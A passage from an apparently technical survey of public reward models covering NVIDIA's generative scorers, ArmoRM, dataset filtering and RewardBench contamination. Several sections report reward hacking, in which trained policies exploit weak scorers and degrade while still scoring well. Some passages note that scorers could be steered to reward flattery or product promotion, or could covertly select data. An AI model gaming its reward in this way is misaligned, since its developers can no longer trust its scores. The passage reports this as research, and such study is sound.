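The formula leaves out the reasoning behind the numbers, so a scorer can earn full reward for a correct verdict with bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) tested generative judges for this problem on HelpSteer3's validation pairs. Correct verdicts came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for an open judge with 7 billion parameters. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the human annotators' reasons closely enough, which may be too strict, since there can be several good reasons to prefer an answer. But when the Alibaba team also rewarded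 judges for giving reasons like the annotators', the judges' verdicts improved. NVIDIA's formula requires three numbers instead of a choice between A and B, which should make lucky guesses rarer.

### From pairs to a reward for each answer

GRPO needs one number for each answer, but the scorer judges answers two at a time. Nano generated 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons, each requiring a run of a 235-billion-parameter model that reasons before it gives a judgment.

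NVIDIA arranged the answers in a ring instead. The scorer compared answer 1 with answer 2, answer 2 with answer 3, and so on, up to answer 16 with answer 1. This takes 16 comparisons per prompt, so a batch of 128 prompts needs 2,048 instead of 15,360. Every answer appears once in the first position and once in the second, which evens out any remaining bias toward one position.

An answer's basic reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons. If both answers in a pair get the same score, NVIDIA uses the ranking k to break the tie, adding 3.5 − k to the first answer's score and k − 3.5 to the second's. Suppose answer 2 scores 4 against answer 1 and ties with answer 3 at 3 points each, with a ranking of 3, meaning that answer 2 is slightly better. The tie-break raises answer 2's score to 3.5 and lowers answer 3's to 2.5, so answer 2's basic reward is (4 + 3.5) / 2 = 3.75.

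The ring saves compute by basing each reward on two verdicts instead of 15, but this means one bad verdict distorts the reward more. The tie-break can also produce odd results, because NVIDIA uses the ranking only for ties. With a ranking of 2, two answers that both score 4 end up three points apart, while answers that score 4 and 3 stay one point apart.

### Keeping answers short

When NVIDIA trained Nano on the basic reward alone, Nano's outputs quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning it writes before its final answer. NVIDIA does not count this as reward hacking, because the reward model scores only the final answer and so cannot reward long reasoning directly. But ordinary chat prompts rarely need that much reasoning.

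NVIDIA therefore adjusted the reward by comparing the lengths of the answers to the same prompt. The shortest reasoning got a weight of 1 and the longest a weight of 0, with the others in proportion between them. NVIDIA subtracted the group's average weight from each weight and added half of the result to the reward. For example, if four answers have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning, their weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5625, so the adjustments are about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. A separate adjustment did the same for the length of the final answer.

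The response with the shortest reasoning and the response with the shortest final answer each gain another 0.5 if their basic reward is in roughly the top fifth of the group. This condition keeps the bonus from going to short but poor responses. NVIDIA reports that outputs became 30% shorter during training without loss of accuracy.

Unlike Amazon's length penalty, NVIDIA's adjustment does not depend on an arbitrary zero point. It also sets no fixed limit, so it does not penalise every answer to a question that needs a long one. However, the adjustment is too large when all the answers are about equally long. If the longest reasoning exceeds the shortest by only ten tokens, their adjustments still differ by 0.5.

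### Reuse in Nemotron-Cascade 2

Another NVIDIA team adopted most of this method within months. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from the same base model as Nano but trained it in a different series of stages. They used Nano's preference data, the same kind of scorer and the same length adjustments, but compared all 120 pairs for each prompt to get a more reliable reward. Over the roughly 30 steps of the RLHF stage, this required about 460,000 comparisons, while the ring would have needed about 61,000. They report no run with the ring, so the value of the extra comparisons is unknown.

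Yang and colleagues also compared training against the scorer to distillation, in which the policy writes an answer and a teacher model's probabilities indicate which tokens to make more or less likely. The table shows Arena-Hard v2 results for both methods when training started from the same checkpoint.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
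| Against the generative scorer | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Against the generative scorer | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation from teachers | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Training against the reward model helped most with creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Distillation did as well or better in a third as many steps, but one of its three teacher models had been trained against the reward model. A policy can therefore acquire a reward model's preferences without training against it directly.

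NVIDIA used Ultra's scorer in much the same way. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised teachers, using the 550-billion-parameter scorer to train the one for chat, and distilled them into the final model. NVIDIA also used an earlier generative scorer to pick the best of several answers from GLM-5, another company's model, for Ultra's example conversations. A later NVIDIA language model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, is the starting point for the experiments in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

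### Whether generative scorers are harder to game

NVIDIA said it used a generative scorer with Nano partly to lower the risk of reward hacking, but it cited other teams' work and reported no comparison of its own. With Ultra, it found that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Generative scorers that reasoned reduced the problem, but "substantial failure cases still remain". NVIDIA responded by training a new scorer on more data, starting from an early version of Ultra.

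An earlier NVIDIA paper, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), compared the two types by training Qwen3-32B against a generative reward model and against a scalar one trained on similar data. Qwen3-32B scored 44.0 on Arena-Hard v2 before this training, 55.6 after training with the generative model, and 47.5 after training with the scalar one. But the generative model also judged each answer by a written criterion, so its larger gain may have come from the criteria rather than the reasoning. The scores are also only for the final policies, and reward hacking may appear only with longer training.

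In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tracked creative-writing policies throughout training. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of stories from Reddit, with the story that had more votes labeled as better. This judge agreed with 79% of the labels it had not seen, and it served as the fixed reference for the rest of the study. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its choices. "Thinking" judges reasoned before choosing, while "Answer-Only" judges chose immediately.

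To train a policy, the team had it write two stories for each prompt and used one of the smaller judges to choose between them. The online direct preference optimisation (DPO) algorithm then made the policy more likely to write the chosen story and less likely to write the other. The team used the reference judge to compare stories from different stages of training and turned the results into Elo ratings, as in chess.

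Thinking judges agreed with the reference judge more often than Answer-Only judges did at every size, but Answer-Only judges trained policies to a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Extra training could also make a Thinking judge less useful. One Thinking judge trained a better policy after 250 steps, when it agreed with the reference judge 79.2% of the time, than it did after further training had raised its agreement to 82.3%.

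In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained against a Thinking judge of the same size. Its rating peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the final version would win only about 15% of comparisons with the best one. By then it also rated below a policy whose judge had received no special training (542). This looks like reward hacking, because the policy got worse while it was still learning to score well with its judge, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

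Both kinds of judge are generative, since even an Answer-Only judge produces its choice as text, so the study does not compare generative scorers with scalar ones. The judges were also trained differently, Answer-Only judges by imitating the labels and Thinking judges by reinforcement learning. The reference judge was an Answer-Only model from the same family, and may have given higher ratings to policies trained by similar judges. The team had another model compare the best outputs in two of the settings, and it chose the Answer-Only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even. Policies could also receive high ratings despite a loss of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy began with the same line.

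These limits leave the ranking of the two judge types uncertain, but reasoning clearly did not prevent a policy's rating from collapsing. There is better evidence that size helps, since larger Answer-Only judges trained better policies even when the judge was bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320. The larger policy's earlier peak fits NVIDIA's observation that stronger policies exploit weak scorers more, and supports its decision to make the scorer as large as Ultra. Anyone who trains against a public scorer can also rate intermediate versions with a separate judge and keep the best one instead of the last.

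### Scorers that follow written principles

NVIDIA trained the reward model for Super to follow principles, which are criteria written in ordinary language. The company says in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) that these principles let it guide the language model's behaviour on topics such as identity and safety.

The method comes from the RLBFF project. Annotators had written a paragraph of feedback on each HelpSteer3 answer, and Wang and colleagues used a language model to turn these paragraphs into short criteria with a yes or no, such as "code readability: no". They kept a criterion only if the other annotators had raised something similar about the same answer. This cut 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000, with 1,414 different wordings after merging. A scorer then read a prompt, one answer and one criterion, and the reward was

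log P(yes) − log P(no).

If the scorer gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, the reward is about 2.2. If it gives both 0.5, the reward is 0. One version of the scorer reasons first and takes more than ten seconds per judgement, while the other takes less than a tenth of a second because it produces only one token.

Ultra's reward model judges pairs of responses by principles that the user supplies. If there are several principles, it judges the pair by each one and then gives overall scores, and only the overall scores are used as the reward. If there are none, according to NVIDIA, it judges general helpfulness. After each round of chat training, NVIDIA tested the policy for weaknesses and prepared data to correct them. The principles let NVIDIA change what the reward model rewarded between rounds.

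It is less clear how faithfully such scorers follow a principle. Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs of answers in which only one answer satisfies a given principle. The fast scorer chose that answer 91.6% of the time and the reasoning scorer 83.8%. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry scorer, which cannot take a principle into account, chose it 89.5% of the time. All the principles describe good qualities, such as clarity and accuracy, so the answer that satisfies the principle is usually also the better one. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how the scorers behave when a principle favors an answer that most people would consider worse.

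This case matters most for misuse. Reversing the sign of a helpfulness scorer gives only a vague target, but someone can write a principle that rewards a specific behavior, such as flattering the user or promoting a product, without needing preference pairs. The reward model might apply such a principle badly, particularly if the principle conflicts with the safety examples in the model's training data, but PrincipleBench does not test this.

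As with other public scorers, a capable chat model could do much the same job, so the release probably adds more reliability than new capability. The largest scorer is also expensive to run, which makes it awkward for small groups to use. The fast scorer is more practical for training a policy on a narrow goal, harmful or not. Safety researchers can use it to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Written principles also make it easier for outsiders to see what a policy learned to do, if its developer publishes them.

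## ArmoRM and other scorers used to filter and label data

Teams that use a public scorer to filter or label data don't have to train a policy against it, because training uses only the resulting dataset. Several of the best-documented projects of this kind use ArmoRM.

### How ArmoRM turns 19 ratings into one score

Converting ratings to preference pairs discards information, because answers rated 1 and 5 then look the same in training as answers rated 2 and 3. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore trained ArmoRM on the ratings themselves. They took 19 kinds of rating, including helpfulness, honesty, safety, code readability and verbosity, from eight datasets and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They then gave an existing Bradley-Terry scorer a new layer that predicts the 19 ratings from the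 model's internal state at the end of the answer.

A small gating network sets how much each rating counts. It reads only the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The final score is

R = g₁r′₁ + g₂r′₂ + … + g₁₉r′₁₉,

where each g is a weight and each r′ is a rating after a correction for verbosity. Suppose that only helpfulness and safety matter. A direct answer has ratings of 0.8 and 0.2, and a cautious one has 0.3 and 1.0. If the prompt produces weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the direct answer wins by 0.74 to 0.37. If it produces weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the cautious answer wins by 0.79 to 0.38. The team trained the gating network on ten sets of preference pairs while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

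The correction was necessary because most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so any mix of them would have favoured long answers. The team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating, r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity, and chose λᵢ so that the result no longer correlated with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset. This removes only the average correlation on that dataset, so long answers may still have an advantage on other kinds of prompt.

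ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Llama-based scorer it was built on, 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo used as a judge, and 89.3 for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter scorer. Wang and colleagues suggested using it as a cheaper replacement for GPT-4 in many annotation jobs. It also scores answers one at a time, which takes less computation than comparing them in pairs.

Training on ratings also helps with filtering. A Bradley-Terry scorer learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in its scores can differ from one prompt to the next, and a single cut-off across many prompts has no firm meaning. ArmoRM's ratings have no such arbitrary constant, although its weights still vary with the prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, points out that because these weights change, no single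 direction in the model's internal state represents what ArmoRM prefers. This makes the overall preference harder to identify, though researchers can still inspect the 19 ratings separately.

Replacing GPT-4 with ArmoRM does not remove GPT-4's influence, because GPT-4 wrote the ratings in UltraFeedback, the largest of ArmoRM's eight rating datasets.

### Choosing the best and worst of five answers

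In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced an algorithm that, like DPO, trains a policy directly on preference pairs. It pushes the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer above that of the rejected answer by a set margin. To make the pairs, they had the model they wanted to improve write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then ranked the answers with PairRM, another public scorer. The top answer became the chosen one and the bottom answer the rejected one.

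In July 2024 the team repeated the Llama 3 experiments using ArmoRM for the ranking. They kept the prompts, starting model and pairing rule the same, so this is a fairly direct test of the scorer's effect. The table shows four of the nine training algorithms they tried. Both benchmarks measure how often a GPT-4 Turbo judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer, and AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length.

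| Algorithm | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM → ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM → ArmoRM | Answer length on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7 → 53.7 | 33.8 → 36.5 | 1,825 → 1,777 |
| DPO | 40.3 → 48.2 | 32.6 → 35.2 | 1,883 → 2,000 |
| IPO | 35.6 → 46.8 | 30.5 → 36.6 | 1,983 → 1,830 |
| KTO | 33.1 → 34.1 | 26.4 → 27.3 | 1,909 → 1,878 |

All nine algorithms did better on both benchmarks with ArmoRM's pairs. The team also changed SimPO's settings between the two versions, so the labels may not account for all of its gain, but settings alone are unlikely to explain why all nine improved.

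The answers may not have improved as much as the scores did. A GPT-4 model judged the answers on both benchmarks, and ArmoRM was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings, so some of the gain may reflect a closer match to GPT-4's preferences. Human votes provide some evidence that the answers improved. After the team trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, the model rose from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. That result combines the effects of the algorithm and the labels.

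Meng and colleagues also heard from users that the released Llama model had become worse at maths and general knowledge. Its score on school maths problems had fallen from 78.5 to 57.4. Training with a lower learning rate kept the maths score at 77.9 but produced a smaller gain on AlpacaEval 2, so the training settings seem to have caused most of the decline.

### Filtering synthetic conversations

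In the projects above, people or other datasets supplied the prompts. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the prompts too. They gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continued with a plausible question, and they then had it answer that question. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote 3 million conversations (Magpie-Air), and the 70-billion-parameter model wrote 1 million (Magpie-Pro).

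The team cut Magpie-Pro and Magpie-Air to 300,000 conversations each, partly by filtering with FsfairX, a public Bradley-Terry scorer. For Magpie-Pro, an answer had to score above −12. For Magpie-Air, it had to score higher than the Llama 3 base model's answer to the same question, which cancels any prompt-specific constant in the scores. Other rules removed repeated questions and those that a small Llama model had rated poorly. From what remained, the team kept the conversations with the longest answers.

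They then trained the Llama 3 8B base model on different versions of the data.

| Training conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Air, 300,000 unfiltered | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Air, 300,000 filtered | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| Pro, 300,000 unfiltered | 21.7 | 15.9 |
| Pro, 1 million unfiltered | 24.2 | 16.7 |
| Pro, 300,000 filtered | 25.1 | 18.9 |
| Pro, 338,000 filtered by other rules, ignoring length | 24.9 | 18.4 |

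Filtering helped Magpie-Pro but made little difference to Magpie-Air. The length rule does not seem to explain the gain. Adding it to the filter in the last row removed the 38,000 shortest answers but raised the scores only to 25.2 and 18.9. But every filter the team tested combined a reward rule with other rules, so the scorer's own contribution is unknown.

Xu and colleagues note that a reward rule can remove repetitive answers and refusals. Dropping refusals could make a model less cautious. A model trained on the filtered Pro set refused 80% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers, compared with 93% for Meta's own chat model. The lower rate may not be due to filtering, because Meta's model had much more training and the team reported no such test for a model trained on the unfiltered set.

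For preference training, the team made two sets of 100,000 pairs by pairing the best and worst of five answers, as scored by ArmoRM. DPO on the Pro set raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.1 to 50.1. The team did not try building the pairs with a different scorer.

*SmolLM2* (2025) describes SmolTalk, a set of 1.1 million examples built to train a small open language model. A 405-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a million three-turn conversations for it using Magpie's method. Smaller Llama models checked these for quality and safety, ArmoRM scored them, and another program removed near-duplicates. About 431,000 reached the final dataset. The paper gives no cut-off for ArmoRM and no count of what each step removed. Training on these conversations gave better results than training on Magpie-Pro, but they were written by a much larger model than Magpie-Pro's, so the comparison is weak evidence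 of the filter's effect.

NVIDIA relied even more heavily on a scorer. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), programs and models generated over 98% of the data that NVIDIA used to turn its base model into a chat model. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, trained on about 10,000 human-annotated examples, scored the synthetic dialogues, and NVIDIA dropped those below an unpublished threshold. The scorer also ranked answers to make preference pairs when NVIDIA could not check the answers with a program or against a known solution. A chat model did this ranking at first, but it identified the better answer in only 54% of RewardBench's hard chat pairs, compared with 87% for the scorer. NVIDIA then used the scorer to select pairs with good chosen answers, 160,000 for DPO and 300,000 under a looser rule for a later stage. NVIDIA did not report results from training without the filter.

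In that later stage, called reward-aware preference optimisation, NVIDIA trained the policy to reproduce the gaps between the scores as well as their order. In simplified notation, the aim is

β log[π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r)] ≈ r(y_c) − r(y_r),

where y_c is the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one and β a constant. The left side measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. A gap of 3 points in the scores therefore calls for a much larger shift than a gap of 0.2. The policy learns how strongly the scorer preferred each answer, although the scorer never sees what the policy writes during this stage.

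A fixed threshold can also change which questions remain in a dataset. NVIDIA found that one model's answers scored higher on synthetic prompts than on prompts from real users, and attributed this to the synthetic prompts being easier. A fixed threshold would therefore tend to remove more of the hard questions, even if their answers were as good as anyone could expect.

### How a bias towards length enters the data

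Suppose a scorer adds 0.5 points for every 100 words, whatever the words say. A model writes four answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Words | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| B | 200 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| C | 400 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| D | 100 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

A is the highest-quality answer and D the lowest, and they are equally long, so a policy trained on that pair would learn nothing about length. The scorer instead chooses C and rejects D, and C is 300 words longer. If this happens across thousands of prompts, length becomes one of the most consistent differences between chosen and rejected answers, and training on the pairs teaches the policy to write more.

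Filtering has a similar effect. A cut-off of 3.6 drops A, the best answer, keeps B and C, and raises the average length from 200 words to 300.

A human reviewer would agree with this pair's label, because C is better than D. The bias lies in which correct comparison entered the dataset, so a reviewer could find it only by looking at many pairs together or by recovering the discarded answers.

### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

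Teams still build data this way. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) say it is common to sample several answers, have a person, a reward model or a chat model choose the best, and pair it with a rejected one. Lambert also notes that no open model released by 2026 comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected that data, so new teams have little to copy if they want to avoid AI labels.

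Researchers were still using ArmoRM in 2025, and for more than making datasets. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) used it to score candidate rewrites of text containing private information, and the scores guided the search for a better version.

Some newer pipelines use a judge that can follow written instructions. NVIDIA, for example, used a generative scorer to select GLM-5's answers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for building training data, also supports this approach. In one of its sample set-ups, GPT-4o mini writes questions and answers from a document, the larger GPT-4o judges them, and the program rejects anything that scores below 0.7. It then tries to repair the rejected examples and can export the results as preference pairs. The judge is a separate model so that the writing model doesn't score its own work too leniently.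 These cases show that filtering no longer depends on small public scorers, but they are too few to establish how widely teams have moved away from them.

### What a trained model inherits

A scorer's influence can pass through several datasets, and the evidence for each step may be in a different paper. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, ArmoRM learned from those ratings, and ArmoRM then labelled the Magpie pairs that made up most of Skywork's first training set. INF Tech trained INF-ORM on Skywork's pairs. A policy trained against INF-ORM today may therefore pick up some of GPT-4's preferences from 2023, even if its developer never used GPT-4, UltraFeedback or ArmoRM.

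Later descriptions of a dataset can omit the scorer. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of training datasets, summarises SmolTalk's sources and names Distilabel, the software that ran the pipeline, but does not mention ArmoRM. SmolTalk contains only the conversations that passed the filter, so an outsider cannot easily work out what the filter favoured.

There is a mathematical argument that labelled pairs can carry a scorer's ranking almost intact. Pukdee and colleagues considered an idealised case in which the chosen answer is the best of N and the rejected answer is the worst of a separate N. If there are no ties and each possible answer is individually rare, their formula for the reward that a new Bradley-Terry model learns from unlimited pairs simplifies to roughly

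(N − 1) × log[q / (1 − q)] + a constant for the prompt.

Here q is the share of possible answers that the original scorer ranks lower. With N = 5, an answer in the middle of the ranking gets 0, one above 80% of the others gets about 5.5, and one above 90% gets about 8.8. The reward rises with q, so the new model ranks answers exactly as the original scorer did, including its mistakes. In practice, both answers come from the same group of N, and the new model only approaches this result as N grows. Real datasets are also finite, and a large N leaves few comparisons between middling answers, so the new model is likely to rank those less reliably.

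That proof is about reward models trained on the pairs. For policies, the best measurement comes from Meng and colleagues' switch from PairRM to ArmoRM, which shows that the choice of scorer can change a policy that never trains against it. It doesn't show that the policies acquired the particular traits that ArmoRM rewards. The switch had no consistent effect on length, since seven of the nine algorithms produced shorter answers on AlpacaEval 2 but five of the nine produced longer ones on Arena-Hard.

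Another of their experiments suggests that length bias in a dataset does carry over to the policy. They modified DPO to divide each answer's log-probability terms by its length, which should reduce the effect of length on training. The change raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1 to 21.0 when the pairs had a strong length bias, but lowered it from 26.8 to 21.7 when the chosen and rejected answers were about equally long. But the two comparisons started from different versions of the model, so length bias may not explain the whole difference.

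It is reasonable to infer, though not established, that SmolLM2 and Nemotron-4 inherited biases from the scorers used on their data. Lambert says that biases in preference data can easily pass to the final model, but does not estimate how much of the bias carries over. To measure this, researchers could filter one pool of conversations with two different scorers, train the same base model on each filtered set, and test the two resulting models on questions where the scorers disagree. Magpie's unfiltered datasets would be a convenient starting point.

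Filtering and labelling give a policy fewer chances to exploit a scorer's mistakes than reinforcement learning does, because the policy cannot keep searching for new answers that score well. But they make deliberate misuse easier to hide, because someone could use a scorer to select conversations that serve a hidden purpose, then publish the dataset without mentioning the scorer. Publishing the scores and the rejected examples with the dataset would make this selection easier to detect.

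## RewardBench and the problem of scoring the scorers

Teams have to choose a public reward model before they can train against it or filter data with it. Outsiders can't run a private reward model, so they have to rely on its owner's claims. With public weights, anyone can give every model the same answers and check how it ranks them. Ai2 launched the first shared test of this kind, *RewardBench*, in March 2024 with public data, code and a leaderboard.

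### Pairs with a checkable difference

Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the chosen answer scores higher, so the arbitrary constant in its scores doesn't matter. The benchmark's paper, *RewardBench*, says the rejected answers have subtle but verifiable faults, such as a bug or a false fact. Ai2 also allows chat models to be tested by having them choose between the two answers.

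RewardBench has about 3,000 items in four categories. *RightDiff* (2026) lists 350 in Chat and 456 in Chat Hard, where the rejected answer may look good but miss what the prompt asked for. *RM-OPD* (2026) lists 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning, of which 984 are about code and 447 about maths. The overall score is the plain average of the four category scores, so each Chat item affects it about four times as much as each Reasoning item.

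Scores rose quickly. ArmoRM averaged 90.8% over the four categories, and by October 2024 Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model led the leaderboard with 93.8%. Skywork's model beat ArmoRM only in Chat Hard, where it scored 91.4% to ArmoRM's 76.8%, a difference of about 67 answer pairs. ArmoRM scored slightly higher in the other three categories.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork had also trained a version that scored 96.8%, but they held it back for more testing, partly because they could not tell whether the score reflected a better reward model or overfitting to the benchmark. By July 2025, Skywork's second generation had raised the public record from 95.1% to 97.8%, which left little room to tell good reward models apart.

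### The overlap with Skywork's training data

In 2024 Nathan Lambert, the first author of RewardBench, learned that several of the top models had trained on prompts from the test. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, he published the script that measured the overlap. The script searches for runs of seven to 13 words shared by a RewardBench prompt and a prompt from Skywork's first dataset. One match is a long request to play a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality.

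Lambert's breakdown adds up to 673 matching RewardBench prompts, which is more than a fifth of the benchmark and the same number that Skywork reports. Of the 673 matches, 530 were maths or coding problems. The six programming languages have similar counts, between 44 and 53 each, so many of the coding matches are probably the same problems in different languages.

Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra, whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B generated from an empty template. Some of RewardBench's prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca, and Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the same prompts, which the model then reproduced. The overlap could therefore have arisen without anyone at Skywork copying the test. The training pairs also used Llama's answers and ArmoRM's labels, so a reward model could be trained on a test question without being trained on the test's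 answers to it.

Skywork found 5,402 matching prompts in its dataset. It removed those that came from Magpie Ultra, which left 445 matches, and retrained both reward models. Ai2 added a flag to the leaderboard for models it knew had been trained on the original data.

The scores rose after the correction, from 92.5% to 93.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger one. Scores in Reasoning, the category with most of the overlap, rose by 0.5 and 2.0 points. If memorized test prompts had been raising the scores, the correction should have lowered them. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs had preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, but they did not check this pair by pair. They also used a validation set to decide when to stop the new training runs, which may have affected the results.

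The correction was also incomplete. Although Skywork removed over 90% of the matching training prompts, 460 RewardBench prompts still share a run of words with the corrected data. Skywork considers these matches scattered and probably harmless, and reports almost identical scores after removing every matching pair. Other popular datasets have the same problem. The older mixture of 700,000 pairs that Skywork used for comparison matches 800 RewardBench prompts, more than Skywork's original data did.

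### When the training data are private

Lambert could find the overlap because Skywork had published its first dataset. Skywork did not publish the 40 million pairs behind version 2, so outsiders have had to look for indirect evidence. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) looked for it using JudgeBench, another public test. Wang is the first author of NVIDIA's HelpSteer papers, and so works on competing reward models.

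Some JudgeBench questions end by asking for the letter of the chosen answer to be repeated five times, as in "KKKKK". The letter also appears elsewhere in the answer, so deleting the instruction and the repeated letters should not make the answers harder to judge. Wang deleted them from 154 pairs and retested five of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter models. Four lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The fifth, the experimental version 2 model that had also trained on pairs with reversed labels, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%.

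That model lost about 21 pairs, while the other four, including the Qwen model that Amazon used, lost seven to nine. The larger drop suggests that the model had learned something about JudgeBench's format, but the sample is small and Wang says the test is not definitive.

Wang argues more broadly that a leaderboard gives less open developers an advantage when it ranks them alongside those who publish their training data. Any developer can train on a public test, or on paraphrases of it that a search for matching words would miss, but this is harder to detect when the developer publishes only weights. Flagging known contamination may therefore encourage others to keep their data private. Wang proposes labelling models by how much their makers disclose, keeping some test data secret, and testing each reward model by using it to train a standard policy. The last option is the hardest to game,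 but it costs far more.

### Four answers instead of two

Ai2 released RewardBench 2 in June 2025, and Malik and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. About 70% of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions from real chatbot users, which the team checked for overlap with 20 common language-model tests. Reward models are therefore less likely to have already trained on the prompts, and a correlation with those tests cannot come simply from shared questions.

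In five of the six domains, the reward model has to give the one good answer a higher score than all three bad ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognise | How Ai2 checked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The accurate answer | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | Programs tested the rule |
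| Maths | 183 | The correct solution | Majority vote among model answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | The answer that rightly declines the request | GPT-4o with written criteria, and people for half the items |
| Focus | 495 | The answer that stays on topic | Ai2 checked the method instead of each item |
| Ties | 102 | All the right answers, where several are equally good | People checked them |

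Some design details limit what the scores mean. In precise instruction following, one language model wrote all four answers to a prompt, so that they would be of similar quality apart from whether they followed the rule. In Safety, the right answer always declines, fully or partly, so a reward model that favoured every refusal would also score well.

A reward model that scores answers at random would get 50% on RewardBench, where it picks the better of two answers, but only 25% if it had to pick the one right answer out of four. The four-answer format is also harder for good reward models. Suppose a model ranks the good answer above any one bad answer 90% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would rank the good answer above all three bad ones only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The true figure would probably be higher, because all three comparisons use the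 same good answer, but some of the fall in scores must come from the format alone.

Ties, by contrast, uses prompts with several equally right answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", red and green are equally right and brown is wrong. Ai2 checks whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored right answers. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.6 for green and 1.0 for brown pass both checks. If green scored 1.2 instead, the scores would pass the first check but fail the second, because red would lead green by 1.8 while green led brown by only 0.2. A policy trained on those scores would learn to say "red" almost every time.

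Scores were about 20 points lower than on the first benchmark. The table combines results from Skywork and Ai2.

| Reward model or judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, original data | 93.8 | 75.8 |
| Skywork 27B, corrected data | 94.3 | 75.3 |
| Skywork 8B, original data | 92.5 | 73.1 |
| Skywork 8B, corrected data | 93.1 | 71.7 |
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 64.9 |

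On the new prompts, both of Skywork's corrected models score slightly lower than the originals. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the correction made the models better overall, despite their higher scores on the first benchmark. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own. They took this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

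Scores on the six domains show differences between training datasets. Ai2 trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on Skywork's pairs and on its own. The model trained on Skywork's pairs scored 92.3% on Focus and 62.5% on Factuality, while the one trained on Ai2's pairs scored 76.2% and 75.4%. Combining the two sets gave the best overall average for every starting model Ai2 tried.

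At the release in June 2025, the top score was 77.2%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. A year later, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported 85.0% with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen chat model that follows a written evaluation procedure and can run code. Extra material for each example raised the score to 86.0%. Without the procedure, the chat model scored 81.1%, more than any model in Ai2's original results. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama scorer from version 2 was close behind the full system at 84.1%.

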